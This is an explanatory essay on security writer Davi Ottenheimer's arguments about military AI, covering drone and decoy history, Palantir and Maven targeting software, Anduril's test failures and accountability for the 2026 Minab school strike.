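# Davi Ottenheimer on military AI, drones and autonomous weapons

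## Who Davi Ottenheimer is and what he writes about war

Davi Ottenheimer has worked in computer security for more than thirty years and also writes about war. He runs a consultancy called flyingpenguin and publishes a blog of the same name, which covers data leaks, encryption, military history, poetry and American politics. Some posts discuss drones, targeting software and who is responsible when a system picks out the wrong person. His published biography lists no military service or work on weapons. He approaches these subjects as someone who checks whether products do what their sellers promise, and who has read enough history to be suspicious of claims that something is new.

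### Career and training

The main source for Ottenheimer's career is his own account, on flyingpenguin's *About* page. He has led security at several technology companies, including Yahoo!, the storage company EMC and the database company MongoDB. At Yahoo! he was the "dedicated paranoid", responsible for the safety of more than two billion users. He also worked at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and at Barclays Global Investors, then the largest investment fund manager in the world. He was an early Qualified Security Assessor, an outside auditor who checks whether businesses that handle payment cards follow the card industry's security rules.

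In 2017 Ottenheimer set up a team to build client-side field-level encryption for a database, which came out in 2019. This encryption scrambles individual entries in a record on the user's own machine before they reach the database, so that whoever runs the database cannot read them and users do not have to trust the operator. Much of his later writing on targeting systems starts from a similar unease about who holds the data and who can change it.

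The work in Ottenheimer's biography closest to drones was on a robotic telescope at the University of Iowa. He built and managed its control systems in 1995, and by his account it was the first in America to run over the internet.

Ottenheimer's interest in war dates from his education. He took a degree in political science and philosophy at Macalester College, where he wrote an honours thesis on the ethics of military intervention. He then earned a master's degree in international history at the London School of Economics, with a thesis on disinformation and asymmetric warfare, meaning conflict between sides of very unequal strength, in which the weaker side relies on cheap or indirect methods. He returned to the London School of Economics as commencement speaker in 2024.

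This background is good preparation for reading old war records and auditing software, but it gives him no inside view of any current weapon. When he writes about one, he relies mostly on press releases, news reports and published documents that his readers could also consult. He says that former employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that sells to armed forces and intelligence agencies, have contacted him over the years to complain about it. He doesn't name them, so nobody else can assess what they told him.

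### The blog

Ottenheimer calls flyingpenguin a blog about "the poetry of information security" and dates it from 22 December 1995. The name must be slightly newer, since he traces it to Linux's choice of a penguin as its mascot, which he heard about at the start of 1996. He wrote the pages by hand for the first years, then announced in a one-sentence post, *Update*, that he now used software instead (Ottenheimer, 2001). The site has no advertisements and sorts its contents under security, history, poetry, energy, food and sailing. In mid-November 2026, the newest titles were about Ethiopia's ban on combustion-engine cars, a poisoned German swimming pool, an outage at the US aviation regulator and the running of the Pentagon.

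His views on war are scattered across short posts, most of them written in reaction to the news. A typical post compares a new announcement with an old episode and draws a sour moral. Some also include jokes and film stills.

His 2026 posts about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, are not about weapons, but they illustrate how he works. In April, in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* on flyingpenguin, he reviewed the model's system card, Anthropic's report on what the model can do and how the company tested it. He found that seven of its 244 pages dealt with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. He searched those seven pages for common security terms, such as "fuzzer" (a program that finds bugs by feeding software malformed input) and "CVE" (the standard catalogue number for a known flaw), and found none. The absence of these terms does not prove that the evidence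 is missing, but an auditor is right to notice it.

In a later post, flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*, Ottenheimer links to half a dozen of his earlier pieces on the subject and concedes that he had not run the audits himself until then. By June, in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), he was advising buyers to put off any decision that relied on the claim. The advice appears below a picture of a 450-foot gas balloon from 1908, whose promoter allegedly sold 250,000 shares on the promise of rapid coast-to-coast travel. Each post gives his position at the time and only part of his support for it.

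The same habits produce weaker work when he is angry. flyingpenguin's *PLTRs_Palantir* begins with online attacks on Palantir's critics, including Ottenheimer, by a group of self-described investors in the company. He partly makes a normal security complaint, that Palantir's platform is closed and customers cannot recover the time and money they spend connecting their systems to it. But he also infers the company's political purpose from the group's memes and insults, which are poor evidence of it because they come from Palantir's admirers rather than the company.

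He is also not always careful about whose words he is using. In that post he tells readers, in his own voice, that if they doubt Palantir they are probably right. In another he attributes nearly the same sentence to US Army intelligence specialists, as a quotation. The source matters because a soldier's report of using a system is evidence about that system, unlike a blogger's slogan.

### One strike, carried out three ways

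Arguments about military AI quickly go wrong when people use one word for several different machines, and that word is usually "drone". It helps to compare the machines using the same strike. Suppose a truck is parked beside a farmhouse, and an armed force wants to destroy it if it is carrying a rocket launcher.

Suppose the force sends a drone, an uncrewed vehicle flown remotely or by its own software. Here a crew flies it from a base that may be very far away and watches the truck on video. People conclude that the long shape under the tarpaulin is a launcher and not a load of pipes. They judge whether a strike would kill anyone in the farmhouse, and a person chooses the moment and fires. The aircraft carries the camera and the missile, and people make every decision about the target, as they would with a pilot in the cockpit.

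Distance may change how readily a government decides to strike, since none of its own people are at risk. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, records that concern and distinguishes it from a wider one about handing the decision to kill to a machine.

The force could use a targeting decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The US military has one called the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets, and to help choose the weapons, in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. In the farmhouse case, such software would combine drone video with satellite pictures and other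 intelligence, mark the truck as a probable launcher, place it high on a list and perhaps suggest a missile. An officer would look at the entry and approve or reject it.

Requiring a person to approve each attack before it happens is known as having a human in the loop. The remote crew met this requirement too, but they had to work out what the truck was, while the officer has to decide whether to accept an identification that has already been made. The officer did not choose which vehicles went on the list or which pictures support the entry. If the satellite image is a year old, the officer will learn that only by checking, and whether anyone checks depends on how much time there is and how many other entries are waiting.

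The human role in targeting can become very small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with representatives of Palantir, whose software underlies Maven. Parts of the process can run automatically, so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A company representative also described the software sending a message over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

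Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop, and also that the system can be adapted to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. By her account, the human's role depends partly on how the customer sets up the software, so two armies could buy the same product and leave their officers with quite different amounts to decide.

Last, suppose the force uses an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A commander decides which valley it may search and for how many hours, and sets the target profile, the description its sensors will try to match, such as a vehicle of a given size with a launch rail on its back. Then someone switches it on. Some time later the truck by the farmhouse fits the profile and the weapon destroys it. People had decided what type of object could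 be attacked and in what area, but nobody made a decision about this particular truck. If it was carrying pipes, no person was in a position to see that before the missile hit.

Weapons like this, which detect a target and apply force based on sensor inputs, have existed for years, according to *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against them. The paper distinguishes them from weapons for which a human operator sets the specific time and place of the attack. Most of the older ones are defensive. They often stay in one spot with their operator beside them, and fixed target profiles limit what they can engage. The campaign worries that newer systems can cover more ground for longer, with profiles that are more complex or that can change. In the farmhouse case, each of those changes widens the gap between what the commander intended to hit and what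 the weapon hits.

One aircraft could, in principle, serve in all three versions of the strike, which is why the terms are so easily confused. *Off the Leash*, a study of British military drone programmes, describes the armed, remotely controlled drone as a "halfway house" to a truly autonomous weapon, because its makers can keep adding features. Shane Harris, writing for the Hoover Institution, says the US Air Force avoids the word "drone" because it suggests a single-minded insect or parasite beyond anyone's control. He says operators prefer "remote piloted aircraft", which makes clear that there is a pilot. Harris expects that term to become less reassuring once people passively oversee a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another.

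Ottenheimer uses the word "drone" more loosely than any of them. In a 2020 post he puts "drones" in quotation marks and applies it to human bomber pilots, whose lives had no value in the first model of nuclear strategy by RAND, an American research institute. This usage has some force as a comment on how planners think of people, but it is no use for describing a machine. A reader who wants to know what he is claiming about a given system has to ask which version of the farmhouse strike he means.

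### His three arguments and their dates

Ottenheimer argues that weapons and tactics presented as new usually have forerunners. flyingpenguin's *Swarms of Decoys Disarmed Anti-Aircraft Defenses… in World War II* pairs a British test of cheap drones, fitted with decoys to confuse air-defence radar, with a story about a wartime bomber crew and some wine bottles.

Ottenheimer argues in flyingpenguin's *How Palantir's "God's Eye" Created the Very Terrorists It Promised to Find* that software sold as a way to find enemies fails when its input data are bad. He says Palantir's system in Iraq marked innocent people as threats.

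In the same post, Ottenheimer makes his argument about accountability, which is that the Iraqis whom the system wrongly marked had no control over what it stored about them, and the company has never had to answer for the harm. Writers on autonomous weapons call a related problem the accountability gap, in which nobody can attribute an unlawful or mistaken killing to any responsible person. Ottenheimer's complaint is slightly different because he names who he thinks is responsible and objects that they face no consequences.

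Neither post is about an autonomous weapon. The British drones carried jamming decoys and attacked nothing. The Iraqi case concerns software that informed soldiers and police at checkpoints, so it is closer to the officer's list than to the weapon searching the valley. Applying either argument to machines that choose and attack targets by themselves would be a further step, which Ottenheimer does not take in these posts.

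The decoy post is from 2020 and reports a test that the Royal Air Force had just carried out, so it cannot be a comment on the drones of 2026. The Palantir post appeared sometime between then and April 2026, but the documents behind it cover 2007 to 2014. The post doesn't discuss the Maven Smart System or the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran campaign, in which Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead.

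Ottenheimer has continued to write about American strikes. His site listed a post titled "Hegseth Claims Every Boat Strike as His Own Order" in November 2026. The title suggests that he is still concerned with responsibility, though it doesn't show what he argues. Palantir also supplies Maven, and his verdict on Palantir in Baghdad may prove right about Maven as well, but confirming that would take evidence about how Maven performs, which a post about checkpoints in 2007 can't provide.

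## Historical precedents for drone swarms and decoys

Ottenheimer claims that new weapons have old forerunners, most directly in a short, partly joking post about decoys on flyingpenguin. This is easier to check than his claims about Palantir, because historians have had eighty years to study the records of the Second World War. Much of the post depends on two words that people use loosely.

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so fifty drones that each fly their own route to their own target are not a swarm. A decoy is a cheap object or signal that makes a defender respond to a false target. Finabel (2025), a European body that promotes cooperation between armies, gives the example of the inflatable Sherman tanks that the Allies set out in south-east England before D-Day to make the Germans expect a landing at Calais. Jamming hides the real target in noise, which a radar operator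 can recognise as a problem, whereas a good decoy makes him think he knows where the enemy is.

### The wine bottles and the jammers

In the 2020 test, the Royal Air Force flew drones from the company Callen Lenz against ground radars standing in for enemy air defences. Each drone carried a modified BriteCloud, a jamming decoy made by Leonardo. Leonardo stated in a press release, which Ottenheimer quotes, that the drones overwhelmed the radars with "electronic noise". Ottenheimer then asks whether any air force had done this before with cheap decoys, and answers with a story from "Paper Bullets", a 1946 report that he attributes to the US Office of War Information.

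In the story, the crew of a Mitchell bomber attacking railways in Italy took leaflets and wine bottles on every trip. A psychological warfare officer could not find the plane on his schedule and asked the crew what they were doing. One of them explained that they first made a fake bombing run over the nearest anti-aircraft guns and threw out the leaflets and bottles. The bottles whistled like bombs, the gunners took cover, and the crew went on to bomb the real target.

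Ottenheimer doubts the story and suggests the men may have made it up to hide how much they drank in the air. He still thinks the idea makes sense, and that the glass might break up enough that the gunners wouldn't suspect a trick. That is a guess, and the evidence for the story is one airman's answer to an officer's awkward questions.

His other example is RAND's first model of nuclear strategy, which assigned no value to the pilots' lives. The plan called for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that carried no bombs, because the United States didn't have enough fissile material to arm them. Their purpose was to overwhelm Soviet air defences with the number of aircraft, which makes this example closer to the British test than the bottles are. But it was a model, and the writer Ottenheimer quotes dismisses it as nonsensical.

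The old and new cases are less alike than the post's title suggests. The bottles, if anyone threw them, were decoys. The drones produced noise, which is jamming, even though Leonardo sells the device as a decoy. Each drone also jammed "individually", and the lines Ottenheimer quotes don't describe any coordination between them. Those lines also don't claim that the drones were the first of their kind; Ottenheimer himself raises the question of novelty and then argues against it.

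Ottenheimer ends with the 1946 report's call for a US Department of Information equal in status to the War Department. His choice of ending suggests that he is more interested in the deception than in the aircraft.

Ottenheimer never lays out his reasoning step by step, but it seems to be that armies have used this tactic before, that what they learned then still applies, and that anyone who presents the tactic as new therefore deserves suspicion. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

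### How old the tactic is

Ottenheimer's post doesn't mention chaff, which would have been a much better example than the bottles. Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar signals. British scientists were experimenting with it under the name "window" by early 1942, and the Harvard astronomer Fred Whipple then developed an American version. Smithsonian magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* describes cardboard packets of 1,000 aluminium strands, later 3,000, each about twelve inches long to suit German radars. One packet could return an echo as large as a B-17 bomber's, so crews called them "dehydrated bombers". One operator might push dozens through a slot in the fuselage.

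Chaff could hide a real force or simulate a false one, so it worked as both jamming and decoy. The magazine credits it with saving an estimated 800 bomber crews, about 8,000 airmen. That estimate depends on guessing how many would have died without chaff. The Allies' use of it is well established, since American factories made nearly 13 million pounds.

The most elaborate use of foil came on the night before D-Day, when the Allies dropped it to simulate two invasion fleets. A Royal Air Force history explains how Robert Cockburn, a British radar scientist, worked out the geometry. The main German coastal radar could not separate objects less than 520 yards apart in range. A bomber flying at three miles a minute and dropping twelve bundles a minute left one every 440 yards, too close together for the radar to separate their echoes. Eight bombers in two lines flew seven-minute oblong circuits,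 moving the pattern forward one mile after each circuit. On radar, this looked like a mass of ships approaching at about eight knots.

Cockburn tested the method on British radar operators who had not been told what to expect, and they reported the largest convoy they had ever seen. On the night of the operation, German commanders issued a full invasion alert for the Calais and Dunkirk area and sent torpedo boats to meet the smaller of the two false fleets. Other Allied aircraft were also jamming German radar, but the planners kept the jamming light to the east so that operators there could see the false fleets.

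Documented operations also used noise to deceive, as the whistling bottles were said to do. Small boats under the ghost fleets played recordings of ships dropping anchor, and bombers elsewhere dropped dummy paratroops with fireworks that imitated a ground battle.

Decoy drones are not new either. Naval Gazing (2020), a blog on naval history, recounts that on the opening night of the air war against Iraq in 1991, American crews launched 37 converted target drones, mostly towards Baghdad. The drones carried radar reflectors and were to circle the city to attract the attention of Iraq's air-defense radars, so that coalition aircraft could attack the radars with missiles that home in on their transmissions. According to the blog, the plan worked brilliantly. The Americans had used cheap drones against real air defenses 29 years before the British tried something similar on a range. Ottenheimer's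 post would have been stronger with this example in place of the bottles.

Other writers take the history of drones and swarming further back. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, McKinnon (2022) traces drones to the "pilotless airplanes" of the First World War. StrategyPage's *Drone Wars Past and Future* (2026) starts in 1849, when Austrian forces besieging Venice sent 200 hot-air balloons with explosives towards the city. The wind carried all but one of the bombs into the sea or empty country. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces swarming to the Parthian horse archers who beat a larger Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BC. Defence and Security quotes the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn on Mongol horsemen, who split into separate units and converged on one point from different angles.

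Ottenheimer makes none of these comparisons himself, but together they establish the starting premise of his argument, that commanders have long sent cheap things to distract or overwhelm defenders and attacked from several sides at once.

### Which lessons carry over

An old tactic is a useful guide to a new one only if the conditions that made it work still hold. The bottles worked because gunners were afraid of bombs and took cover, which an automated defence would not do. Whipple added more strips because they confused the people watching the screens, but whether foil fools software that sorts radar echoes depends on how its makers built the software. It is also possible to draw too broad a lesson from a precedent. The Austrian attack on Venice showed that balloons don't work as uncrewed bombs, but almost every later kind has worked.

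Some decoy methods from the Second World War still work against drones. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is using a ghost army of fake HIMARS* describes wooden copies of an American rocket launcher that Ukrainian forces left for Russian drones to find. The copies looked real from above, so the drones passed on their coordinates, and Russian ships fired ten cruise missiles at the first batch. The article compares the copies to the inflatable tanks of the Second World War. The comparison is exact, because the decoys worked against cameras on drones just as they had against cameras on piloted aircraft in 1944.

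The need for secrecy also seems to have carried over from chaff to drone swarms. The Allies at first withheld chaff because they feared Germany and Japan would copy it. According to StrategyPage (2021), an Israeli special operations unit called the Ghost Company tested swarms of small drones in secret for a similar reason, since an enemy who knows about a swarm can find ways to defeat it.

Flyingpenguin's *Ukraine Credits Drone Swarms With Defeating Entire Columns of Russian Armor*, which Ottenheimer wrote in the early months of Russia's 2022 invasion, describes how small groups of Ukrainian volunteers rode quad bikes through forest to reach the sides of Russian columns stuck on paved roads. In an article Ottenheimer quotes about the drone unit Aerorozvidka, Honchar calls this the future of warfare, with swarms of small teams overwhelming a heavier enemy. Ottenheimer replies that it sounds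 like the past. He adds that he was giving talks on the subject at least ten years earlier, when he was "working on swarm drones", though he doesn't say what those drones were or who wanted them.

Ottenheimer's precedent is an American column in Cuba in 1898. A soldier recalled that it had 252 rows of men and stretched for about a quarter of a mile, and that a wagon or a puddle could hold up the whole column while each row filed past. The account explains well why a long force on a narrow road keeps stalling, whether it is made up of trucks or marching men. But nobody attacks the column in the passage he quotes, so it supports the comparison only on the stalling, not on the attack. The swarm in this case is also made up of people on quad bikes. Precedents for people ambushing a column are easy to find, but they reveal little about drones that coordinate with one another.

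Ottenheimer does consider one tactic used in Ukraine new. Russian jamming also interfered with Russian drones, so the Russians had to switch it off before launching their own. Aerorozvidka waited for that moment, then launched its drones to attack the jamming vehicles. Ottenheimer compares this to the earlier tactic of attacking anti-aircraft guns when they stop firing to let their own planes take off.

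He also says he warned about this in October 2019. His flyingpenguin post from that month, *Drone Wars in Syria*, discusses an attack by 13 drones on Russia's Khmeimim airbase in January 2018. He quotes a report by AINonline (2019) in which a Russian general says the drones drew back at the edge of the Russian jamming, looked for gaps in it and then tried to get through. Ottenheimer notes Russia's dependence on "primitive jamming systems", but he doesn't predict how anyone would exploit it, so "warned" overstates it. He also notices that the report's figures, seven drones shot down and seven jammed, add up to 14 rather than 13. Intelligent Aerospace (2019) gives the Russian defence ministry's figures as seven shot down and six jammed.

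Syria was a better guide to Ukraine than Cuba was, because the same army was relying on the same kind of defence only four years later and was likely to have the same weaknesses. Ottenheimer tends to prefer older precedents, even though more of the circumstances have changed since then.

### Coordination without an operator

The biggest problem with applying lessons from old swarms to modern ones is that a modern swarm may have nobody directing its parts. In October 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small drones called Perdix from two fighter jets over California. William Roper, the official in charge, said the drones did not follow a program written in advance, according to Behind the Black's *Pentagon test flies a swarm of 100 micro-drones*. They exchanged information and adjusted as others joined or dropped out, and the swarm had "no leader". Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm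 heralds a future of autonomous war machines* reported that a human controller still set the objectives.

Fairly simple machines can move as a group without a leader. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains this with "boids", simulated birds that follow three rules: stay near the others, avoid hitting them, and match their speed. On a computer screen, a thousand boids following these rules look like a flock, although none of them is in charge. A military swarm adds a task, such as searching an area and sharing what each drone finds.

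This changes what a defender can do. An enemy of the Parthians could try to kill their commander or frighten the riders. The D-Day ghost fleets needed fourteen bombers, with extra navigators to hold the pattern and men to throw out the foil, so losing a few crews could have spoiled the deception. A leaderless swarm has no commander to kill, and it may keep going after losing some of its drones. But the drones need to exchange messages, which an enemy may jam, and they follow rules, which an enemy may learn to exploit. Horse archers are not a precedent for either weakness. History still supports advising defenders to expect attempts to overwhelm them, but the old remedies may fail.

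How much this damages Ottenheimer's argument depends on how many so-called swarms coordinate, and many do not. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that Russia could launch many drones at once but had not yet achieved swarming. In *The Swarm War Future?*, the columnist Bay (2021) considered the 25 Iranian drones that hit Saudi oil sites in 2019 closer to cruise missiles, because each followed its own program.

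In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in wooden sheds on trucks and sent them against Russian airfields. Scientific American uses the operation to show how much damage drones can do with preset targets and no communication between them. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* compares it to British commando raids on German airfields in Egypt in 1942, and argues that the best place to destroy aircraft has always been on the ground.

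The precedents hold up less well for the systems in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The report describes small groups of armed Ukrainian drones and calls such swarms a battlefield staple. The drones run software from the American startup Swarmer that decides which of them attacks first and when. A human commander used to make those decisions, though they matter less than choosing whom to attack.

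### How suspicious to be of novelty

Ottenheimer doesn't always apply the suspicion he recommends. In flyingpenguin's *Killer Drone Swarms Are Here*, a few lines of news with no history, he repeats without challenge that Israel's use of a swarm in Gaza in mid-May 2021 "is thought to be the first" in combat. He then mentions drones that fell out of the sky in Shanghai and the US Marines' purchase of an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles while waiting for a target.

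Fox News traced the Gaza claim to the magazine New Scientist, which had said only that this might be the first case. Ottenheimer quotes a line saying that the swarm was used to "locate, identify and attack" militants. But in the account that Bay takes from Kallenborn, the drones found targets and passed them to mortar and missile units, so "killer" is the wrong word for them. Kallenborn inferred from the drones' coordinated searches that they were making decisions together. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East* noted that much about the technology and its use remained undisclosed.

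Arthur Holland of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by IFLScience, thought that the system probably fell well short of the large, intelligent swarms that might one day disrupt warfare, but that it was "a notch up" in autonomy if the reports were true. Three months before the operation, Verbruggen (2021) had written in *Drone swarms* that such weapons were coming to war "sometime" but "just not today". Whether Gaza proved her wrong depends on how strictly one defines a swarm. It is more useful to ask what the drones decided for themselves than whether anyone had done it before.

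A weapon with a long history can also come to be used in a very different way. *Achtung Swarm*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University in 2025, discusses tanks and aircraft between the world wars. Armies had used both in limited roles in the First World War, with tanks supporting infantry and aircraft mostly scouting or fighting each other. Theorists such as Heinz Guderian then worked out how to use them in large numbers to break through a whole defensive system. A sceptic in 1935 could have said correctly that armies had used tanks since the last war, but that would not have helped anyone predict how they would be used in the next one.

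Larger numbers may be having the same effect with drones. The Americans launched 37 decoys on one night in 1991. According to a Hoover Institution essay written four years into the war in Ukraine, the 9,000 drones Ukraine uses each day have ended the massed use of armour. The essay's claim that drones have replaced almost everything crewed aircraft do goes too far. Still, knowing that pilotless aircraft first flew in the First World War is little help to a commander who has to move tanks under that many drones.

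Precedent can also be a reason to worry more, as it is in The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New*. The article opens with a million card-sized drones that hunt people by their appearance and kill without further orders, and says that lethal autonomous weapons have a long history. Ottenheimer uses precedent mainly to deflate hype, which works against a press release but doesn't show that the weapon being promoted is harmless.

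## Whether automated targeting is reliable and who answers for it

Ottenheimer alleges that Palantir's software picked out innocent people in Iraq and that the company never answered for it. These claims are hard to check because armies publish little about how their targeting software performs.

He is harsher still about Tesla. In flyingpenguin's *Tesla Crashes on Full Self Driving (FSD) v13 Into Pole, Destroys Cybertruck*, he calls its "Full Self-Driving" feature one of the "most brazen frauds in automotive history". He says it has taken billions from customers since 2016, and that former Tesla engineers have testified that the deception was deliberate. The post is about cars, which don't face enemy jamming, so it is not evidence about weapons. But it shows that he blames sellers above all for what they knew at the time of sale.

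The Tesla and Palantir posts describe different faults. The Tesla hit a pole because the machine failed. Palantir's software in Iraq could have worked perfectly, storing a record and showing it to a soldier at a checkpoint, and the soldier could still have pursued the wrong man because the record was false. Better engineering might fix the Tesla's fault, but it wouldn't correct the false record. It might even do harm, since a fast and dependable system shows the same error to more soldiers.

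### Anduril's crashes

Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software to run them, has had a run of mechanical failures. In November 2025 Reuters obtained an Air Force summary of tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground, and a second spiralled to earth shortly afterwards in a separate test. The Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for more of them on the same day.

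The company had trouble in Ukraine too. Mid Bay News reports that Ukrainian forces received about 40 of its smaller Ghost reconnaissance drones in 2022. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Ukrainian personnel found the Ghost struggled when the Russians jammed satellite navigation. The article also summarises a Wall Street Journal report on failures in the United States. In May 2025 more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice software did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

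Anduril answered in a blog post that "We do fail … a lot". Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said on X that the company would not slow down, and that slowing down was the opposite of how to build safe and powerful weapons. The Daily Wire, which quoted his remarks and defended the company, added that treating routine setbacks as alarming could make the whole American defence industry too cautious as China grows stronger.

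This is a fair reply about the crashes at Eglin. An air force tests drones over a range so that they fail there first, and two crashes mean little unless we know how many flights went well. Officials had presumably agreed to the contract before that day's flights, though the timing looks bad. The idle boats may even be reassuring, since most people would want a boat to stop if it no longer responded to commands.

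The reply works less well for the Ghost, because Ukrainian soldiers were relying on it in a war against an enemy who could be expected to jam it. Luckey has also said that Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. The Defense Post reports that interviews with former staff, military officials and drone operators in Ukraine pointed to a gap between the company's public claims and its drones' performance. A company can't fairly ask for patience with a prototype while advertising the product as proven in battle. Ottenheimer's distrust of sales claims seems justified here.

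These reports are about machines that fell, stopped or lost their way, and none describes an Anduril drone attacking the wrong person. The people operating the machines could tell that something had gone wrong, but a targeting system working from a false record gives no such warning.

### The school in Minab

At around 10.45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the dead at 175 or more, including scores of young children, while Airwars counted at least 157. Reportedly, the missile hit the building that planners had chosen, but they had misidentified it.

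Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, says that a Pentagon investigation provisionally found the United States responsible for the mistake. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, and it became a target because intelligence from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still showed it as part of the base. The Times found from geospatial data that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, so some of the targeting data was about ten years out of date.

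Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, comes next in the reported chain. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that blames outdated data and the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Many early reports had blamed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but heise online says a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. Forecast International also thinks a widely repeated description of Claude's role was inaccurate.

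Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target from Maven before anyone orders a strike. He also writes that it is unclear whether AI played any role at Minab.

The military did little to clear this up in the first weeks. Asked about the school on television, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and that "we never target civilians". His office referred questions about AI to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region and declined to comment while the investigation was open. Central Command did not disclose whether Maven had recommended the school as a target or only displayed a target planners had already chosen. It also did not say who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or whether anyone looked at a recent image first.

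Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was much more open about the campaign as a whole. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes him predicting that people would remember it as the first large combat operation "driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. He may be right. If AI drove the campaign, an obvious question is whether it contributed to the worst known error of the first day, and Sankar's description makes the military's silence harder to defend.

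### Who could have stopped it

The people who maintained the intelligence record had the most time, roughly a decade, to compare it with a newer image. The fence was visible enough for a newspaper to find. Correcting the entry would have removed the school from every list that used it.

Maven's designers and administrators could have helped, if the entry passed through Maven. The system's map outlines possible targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, but this protects a school only if somebody has entered it as a school. The software could compare the date of a record with the date of the latest imagery and hold back any target that nobody has checked for years. Such checks are routine in data management, and Ottenheimer's old question about who holds the data and who can change it applies to a target list as much as to a customer database.

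The officer who approved the strike could have asked for a fresh image, but whether that was realistic depends on how quickly targets had to be approved. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warns that people "may rely too much on the system" and fail to double-check it. An officer with a long list of targets and a few moments for each can refuse any of them, but has little reason to question this one, because it looks like all the others on the screen. The commanders who decided how many targets to hit on the first day also decided, in effect, how much each one would be checked.

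The crew that launched the missile had the least chance of seeing the building, because people firing a cruise missile at distant coordinates are unlikely to see it at all.

The Minab strike supports Ottenheimer's claim that software for finding enemies fails when its data are bad, but it gives less support to his view of who is to blame. In the Iraq case he blames Palantir, but the false record behind the Minab strike came from a government agency, and planners working from paper could have made the same mistake. American planners made a very similar one in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while trying to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still had the embassy at its old address. Palantir would deserve part of the blame for Minab if its product hid the age of the record or ranked the target so highly that checking seemed unnecessary, but the reporting doesn't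 establish either.

Such questions may be impossible to settle for some strikes. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent investigated, a military spokesperson told them that the armed forces cannot determine whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

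Having no record is worse for accountability than a refusal to comment. Central Command may eventually publish what it knows about Minab, but nobody can publish a record that doesn't exist. The United States has admitted killing Al-Rawi, but his family has no way to learn whether an officer misjudged a picture or accepted a bad recommendation. Software can log what it recommended, on what data and to whom, and the Pentagon is a large enough buyer to insist on it.

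Armed forces tend to play down the software's role. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites the Israeli military's statement about its operations in Gaza that information systems are "merely tools for analysts". If so, the analysts answer for every target they approve, which is a clear rule but a harsh one for analysts who can't see how the tool arrived at its suggestion.

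### Whether human error leaves the same gap

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. He expects that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. He also argues that human error leaves accountability gaps too. For example, a soldier who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has generally not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intent.

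The Minab attack supports Heller's argument that an accountability gap can arise without autonomous weapons. People chose the target and approved the attack, but if everyone in the chain sincerely believed that the building was part of the base, none of them may have committed a war crime.

His point about accuracy is harder to apply. The missile hit where it was aimed, and that made things worse, because a miss might have spared the school. A machine would have done better only if it had examined the building on arrival, recognised a school and turned away, as some future weapon may do. One that only follows the coordinates it is given would have destroyed the school just as this one did. A wrong entry or a faulty target profile can also misdirect every weapon that uses it, whereas one soldier's mistake usually affects only his own actions.

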